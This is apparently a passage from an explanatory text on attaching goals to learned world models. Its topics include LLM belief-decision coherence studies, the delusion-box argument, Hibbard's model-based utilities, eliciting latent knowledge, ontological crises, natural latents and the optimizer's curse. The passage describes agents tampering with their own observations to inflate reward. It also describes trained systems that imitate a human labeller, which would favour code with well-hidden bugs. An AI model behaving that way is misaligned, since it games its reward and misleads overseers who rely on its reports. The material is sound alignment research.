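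Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model for 16 outputs per case, including a probability, ratings in words, and decisions under different payoffs. The 1,500 cases covered kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. The researchers tried to explain all 16 outputs with one hidden number per case, which they interpreted as a degree of belief. This worked well for the strongest models. A belief inferred from either the stated probabilities or the decisions predicted the other.

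The strongest models also adjusted their decisions sensibly when the payoffs changed. "Act if the probability is above 33%", "a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm" and a bet at 2 to 1 all call for the same decisions. Weaker models applied different thresholds depending on the wording, but these differences largely disappeared in the strongest model. The models' beliefs depended on more than their weights, though. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which chain of reasoning they produced.

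Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues ran a more direct version of the replacement test in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026). They gave six small models a set of facts, such as a student's exam record, and asked for the probability of an outcome, such as the student dropping out. In a new conversation, they gave the same facts with payoffs attached. If the penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, the model should offer support whenever the probability is at least 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9%. Changing the penalties should change this threshold but not the probability.

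When the models answered without reasoning first, their probabilities shifted by about 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation once the payoffs appeared. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. The researchers then trained the models to keep their original probability and choose the action it implied. The shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12, and contradictory decisions became less common in every model.

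How well the improvements carried over to new situations depended on what was new. With unfamiliar subjects, the trained models' probabilities shifted two to three times as much as with familiar ones, but the models applied the payoffs about as well. With unfamiliar descriptions of the payoffs, the probabilities stayed almost as steady, but the models made more wrong decisions. We would expect this if forming a belief and applying a utility were partly separate skills, although answers alone can't show whether they use separate parts of the network. The utilities in these tests also came from the prompt, so the tests measure whether a model can use a goal somebody gives it, not what goals it has of its own.

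## Attaching a utility function to a learned model

Researchers who tested language models with payoffs stated the payoffs in ordinary words, and each model had to connect those words to what it had learned about students or patients. An engineer who attaches a utility function to a learned world model has to make that connection deliberately. The function's input has to be something the model represents, but those representations may consist only of arrays of numbers, and the engineer may not know which of them, if any, stand for a clean plate or a healthy patient.

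### Utility defined on observations

Defining utility on the agent's observations, such as its camera images or a reward signal, avoids the problem of translating goals between models. Engineers know the format of the observations in advance, and it stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc (2011) notes this advantage in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* but finds the approach unsatisfactory, because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and observations are only a proxy for that.

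Suppose a robot's utility is the number of clean plates its camera shows. It loses utility whenever it looks away to wash another plate, and it could get very high utility by hanging a photograph of clean plates in front of the lens.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised this kind of tampering in 2011 as a *delusion box*, which lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) summarises their argument. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent with a delusion box can give itself a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent would average 0.8 without using the box, and it believes with probability p that the box exists. Its expected reward per step is then at least p if it uses the box and at most 0.8p + (1 − p) if it doesn't. The second figure assumes a reward of 1 at every step if there is no box. Using the box gives a higher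 expected reward once p exceeds about 0.83, and the agent can raise p by experimenting.

Ring and Orseau argued, without a complete proof, that three kinds of agent would use the box: those that maximise a reward signal, those that try to reach a goal defined by observations, and those that try to predict their next observation.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard's remedy is to define utility on the variables of the learned model. The agent starts with its history h, which contains all its past actions and observations, and finds the model q that best balances simplicity against a good fit to that history. It then calculates the probability of each possible sequence of hidden states, z. The utility of the history is an average over those sequences:

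u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here u_q scores the hidden states and, if the designer wishes, the history. It matters that the history includes actions, because a robot that remembers hanging up the photograph has no reason to conclude from it that the plates are clean.

Hibbard illustrates this with a world that has three yes-or-no variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is "yes" if exactly one of the previous r and v was "yes", except that one time in a hundred the result is reversed. The agent has sensors for s and v but not for r, and it can make both sensors show any value. It also makes a guess at each step, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise. The agent has this description before it has a model.

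While learning, the agent finds that its two readings usually repeat in a cycle of seven different steps. Two yes-or-no variables can't explain this, so the agent infers a third. The simplest model that fits contains r, the only variable that matches the description.

The agent chooses not to tamper with its sensors because it would then have to predict r from memory. As long as it leaves them alone, it always knows r, because r is the value s had one step earlier. Predictions from memory would soon be right only 99% of the time and, as unseen random changes accumulated, would end up hardly better than a coin toss.

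This agent keeps watching because it earns utility by guessing correctly. Hibbard points out that in a world without random changes, it would stop valuing observations once it had learned an accurate model. The robot with the plates has a different reason not to tamper. Its model, if accurate, predicts that the plates behind the photograph will stay dirty. Hibbard offers two tiny examples rather than a proof that covers a broad class of agents.

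### Finding the right variable

The remedy works only if the description matches something in the model. Chess programmers can define utility in the model's terms because they know the whole model in advance, while designers who know nothing about the environment can't define a model-based utility function at all. Most practical tasks fall between these two cases. For these, Hibbard suggests that designers could supply text, images or recordings, and a program could look for a structure in the learned model that fits them. For example, if utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the program has to find the parts of the model that represent Smith and his health.

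The match also has to be unique. If the small world had two hidden variables, or none, the agent would have no single variable to guess and would have to fail or go on learning. Hibbard assumes a suitable matching program exists but doesn't describe one. LeCun's intrinsic cost needs a similar match, because it also scores states of a learned model. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard predicted that future systems would learn models more complex than human mental models, which would make it harder to check that the program had found the right variable.

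Developers could instead train the system to report the variable they care about. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that rewarding correct reports can't guarantee honest ones. In one example, developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using only code that a human engineer can label reliably. The system can get a perfect score by reporting its own beliefs about the code or by predicting what the engineer would say. These policies give different answers only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

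If the training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that perform optimally on the training examples, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer, even though every label was correct. If the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every optimal system imitates the engineer. A utility function that used the imitator's answers would give the highest score to code with well-hidden bugs, and hiding bugs is another form of tampering with observations. LawZero faces the same difficulty if "the drug works" comes to mean "experts would call the drug effective".

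The theorem shows that good behaviour in training can't rule out imitation, but it doesn't show that imitation is likely. Developers might be better able to rule it out with evidence from inside the network. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, so their result doesn't cover the further problems that arise when the variables differ.

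### When the model changes

Suppose an agent's first model describes the world in terms of materials, and its utility is the mass of diamond. It then adopts a more accurate model made of atoms, which has no variable called "diamond". An engineer might translate the goal by counting carbon atoms that are bonded to four other carbon atoms, as they are inside a diamond. But every molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature, also contains one such atom, so the agent might make neopentane instead of diamond.

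The engineer could exclude the gas by requiring a large crystal, but would then have to decide how large it must be and whether to count lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon with the same number of bonds in a different arrangement. As in the doctor's ontological crisis over "cure", the original utility function doesn't determine either. If the agent later adopts quantum field theory, its model will treat atoms as patterns in fields rather than as basic objects, and the engineer will have to translate "bonded carbon atom" as well. De Blanc gives a similar example of an agent that tries to keep a region at a certain temperature, a goal that depends on the movement of atoms.

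De Blanc proposed an automatic translation for models with a finite number of states. A function φ takes each state of the new model and gives the probability that it corresponds to each state of the old one. The new utility is the average of the old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σₖ φ(k | s) · U_old(k)

De Blanc chooses φ by measuring how well each model can simulate the other. A program translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. In matrix form, φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁ for every action, where T₀ and T₁ are the old and new transition functions and φ⁻¹ is a second function that translates from old to new. The program also runs this comparison in the other direction, compares the predicted observations, and looks for the pair of translations with the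 smallest total KL divergence.

He tested this on an agent whose world model is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right end. It can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the search, rounded slightly. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing on the third of the original four squares.

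| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Utility if the goal was square 4 | Utility if the goal was square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The correct result for the other goal is less clear, because the old square 3 was two steps from the left end and one from the right, and no square in the longer corridor is both. Under the translated goal, the agent prefers the square next to the right end, although the original goal gave no reason to measure from the right.

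De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same.

Jessica Taylor, who proposed the obliqueness thesis, has a more basic objection. Translation is straightforward if the new model agrees with the old one and only adds detail. But new theories in physics have contradicted old ones, so a translation has to distort the old goal somewhere. An engineer can choose the translation with the least distortion, but only after choosing how to measure distortion. Taylor sees no rational reason to favour one measure over another, and thinks the choice is more like a preference. In the corridor example, an engineer who cared about the distance from the left end could reasonably use a measure that sent the agent to the middle square.

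The objection matters little when all sensible translations agree, as they do about the right end of the corridor or an ordinary diamond. It matters more for an agent that searches for the highest utility, because the search may lead to cases like neopentane, where the translations disagree. Nobody has found a method that avoids the problem, but few people seem to have tried, so the lack of a known method is weak evidence that none exists.

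### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent has access to both models, but an AI that tries to help a person can read only its own model, not the person's. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this makes it hard even to say what the AI should learn.

People mostly value things they infer rather than things they sense. Someone may care whether a stranger is happy, and a smiling face is only evidence of that. In statistics, a variable that a model uses but nobody observes directly is called a *latent variable*. Wentworth claims that human values are functions of the latent variables in people's own world models. People also want what they value to be true, not just to believe it is. But some latent variables don't correspond to anything real. If a person values the happiness of ghosts, and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do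 to help.

If the AI plans with the person's model, its predictions will be wrong wherever the person is mistaken, but the AI's own model may not contain the variables that the person cares about.

Asking people what they want doesn't remove the difficulty. In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One of these worlds has a genocide in a remote country, but few of the pictures show any sign of it. The person ranks a world low only if they see mass graves in the news, so the AI may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but people can't foresee all the effects of a complicated action, and some actions may not fit their model of the world at all. Someone who lived before modern biology, for example, would have had no way to think about genetic engineering.

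Observing the person has limits too. Most people's choices have no effect on a stranger in a distant country, so they provide no evidence of how much anyone cares about that stranger.

Wentworth thinks that some latent variables refer to something outside a person's head. Trees, for example, have so much in common that examining one helps predict others. An alien with a very different world model could notice the same pattern, which suggests that some concepts might translate between any two good models.

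### Variables that different models share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that this is possible under certain conditions. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas in a sealed container, and Alice's latent variable is temperature. It approximately meets two conditions:

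- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows the temperature, the state of one region gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either region alone is enough to work out the temperature.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. If Bob's latent variables also satisfy mediation, then Alice's latent, the temperature, is a function of his, so it can be calculated from their values. This is because Bob's variables must contain all the information the two regions share, which includes the temperature.

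Redundancy is necessary for this guarantee as well as sufficient. Bob could use the complete state of either region as his latent variable, since each satisfies mediation. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if she can calculate her variable from each region separately.

The theorem also covers approximate cases. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch usually shows whether most of the first batch were heads, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's exact bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

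A goal about temperature could therefore carry over from Alice's model to Bob's without anyone choosing a measure of distortion. But the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and somebody still has to find it. Natural latents don't always exist, and many things people value may not be natural latents. For example, a stranger's private happiness may leave too few traces for anyone to work it out from two separate sources. The theorem also requires the agents to agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else.

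The redundancy condition is strict, and researchers have tried to relax it. Suppose the temperature in a bathroom affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. Neither observation reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature isn't a natural latent in the strict sense. But once an observer has seen the mirror, looking at the person's skin adds almost nothing to what the observer knows about the temperature, and vice versa. This is a weaker form of redundancy. When it holds, is there always a coarser variable, such as "warm or cold", that each observation reveals on its own?

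In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, but one step was invalid. In August 2026, Lorell produced a new proof with the help of AI models and verified it in the proof checker Lean. It shows that the total error of the coarser, deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic latent. Later proofs reduced the factor to 96 and extended the result, with different bounds, to more than two observed variables.

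These bounds are still too loose for most purposes. With a factor of 1,771, an original error of 0.001 bits allows an error of almost 1.8 bits, which is more information than a yes-or-no variable can hold. With a factor of 96, the same original error allows about 0.1 bits. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is close to 2. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises research on natural latents for having too few worked examples and being vague about how the mathematics applies to them. Nobody has yet used these theorems to attach a human goal to a large learned model.

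### Why planners find errors

Even a utility function attached to the right variable will contain mistakes, and so will the model. These mistakes matter more than their average size suggests, because a planner picks the plan with the highest estimated utility, and a plan can score highly either because it is good or because the mistakes inflate its estimate.

Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the planner overrates the plan that looks best by about 3.2 standard deviations. The figure is 1.5 with 10 plans and 4.9 with a million, so the overestimate grows as the planner considers more plans. This does no harm here, because the plans are equally good.

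The harm comes when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the planner considers 500 familiar plans, each with a true utility of 10, and 500 strange ones, each with a true utility of 5. The errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar plans and 5 for the strange ones, because it has little experience with plans like these.

| Type of plan | True utility | Highest estimate, on average | After subtracting three correct standard deviations | After subtracting 3 from both |
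|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Strange | 5 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 17.2 |

A planner that relies only on its estimates will usually choose an unfamiliar plan with an estimated value of about 20 and an actual value of 5. A cautious planner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. With a penalty of three standard deviations, it usually chooses a familiar plan whose actual value is close to the estimate.

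This works only if the planner has an accurate measure of how unreliable its estimates are. In the last column, it incorrectly uses a standard deviation of 1 for the errors of every plan, so it subtracts 3 from both estimates and still chooses a strange plan. Engineers often estimate uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much they disagree, but models trained on the same data may make the same mistake, and then their disagreement understates the uncertainty. The penalty also has to grow with the number of plans, because a larger search finds larger errors.

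Caution can help with an uncertain goal too. An agent that isn't sure how to translate "diamond" could keep several definitions and prefer plans that score well on all of them. It would then make ordinary diamonds instead of neopentane, as long as at least one definition excluded the gas. If every definition counted carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, the agent would be confident that the tanks of neopentane contained diamond.

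Caution can lead an agent to reject good plans because they are strange. It also can't supply information the model lacks. A robot that never learned that some cups are fragile may handle all of them with the same confidence.
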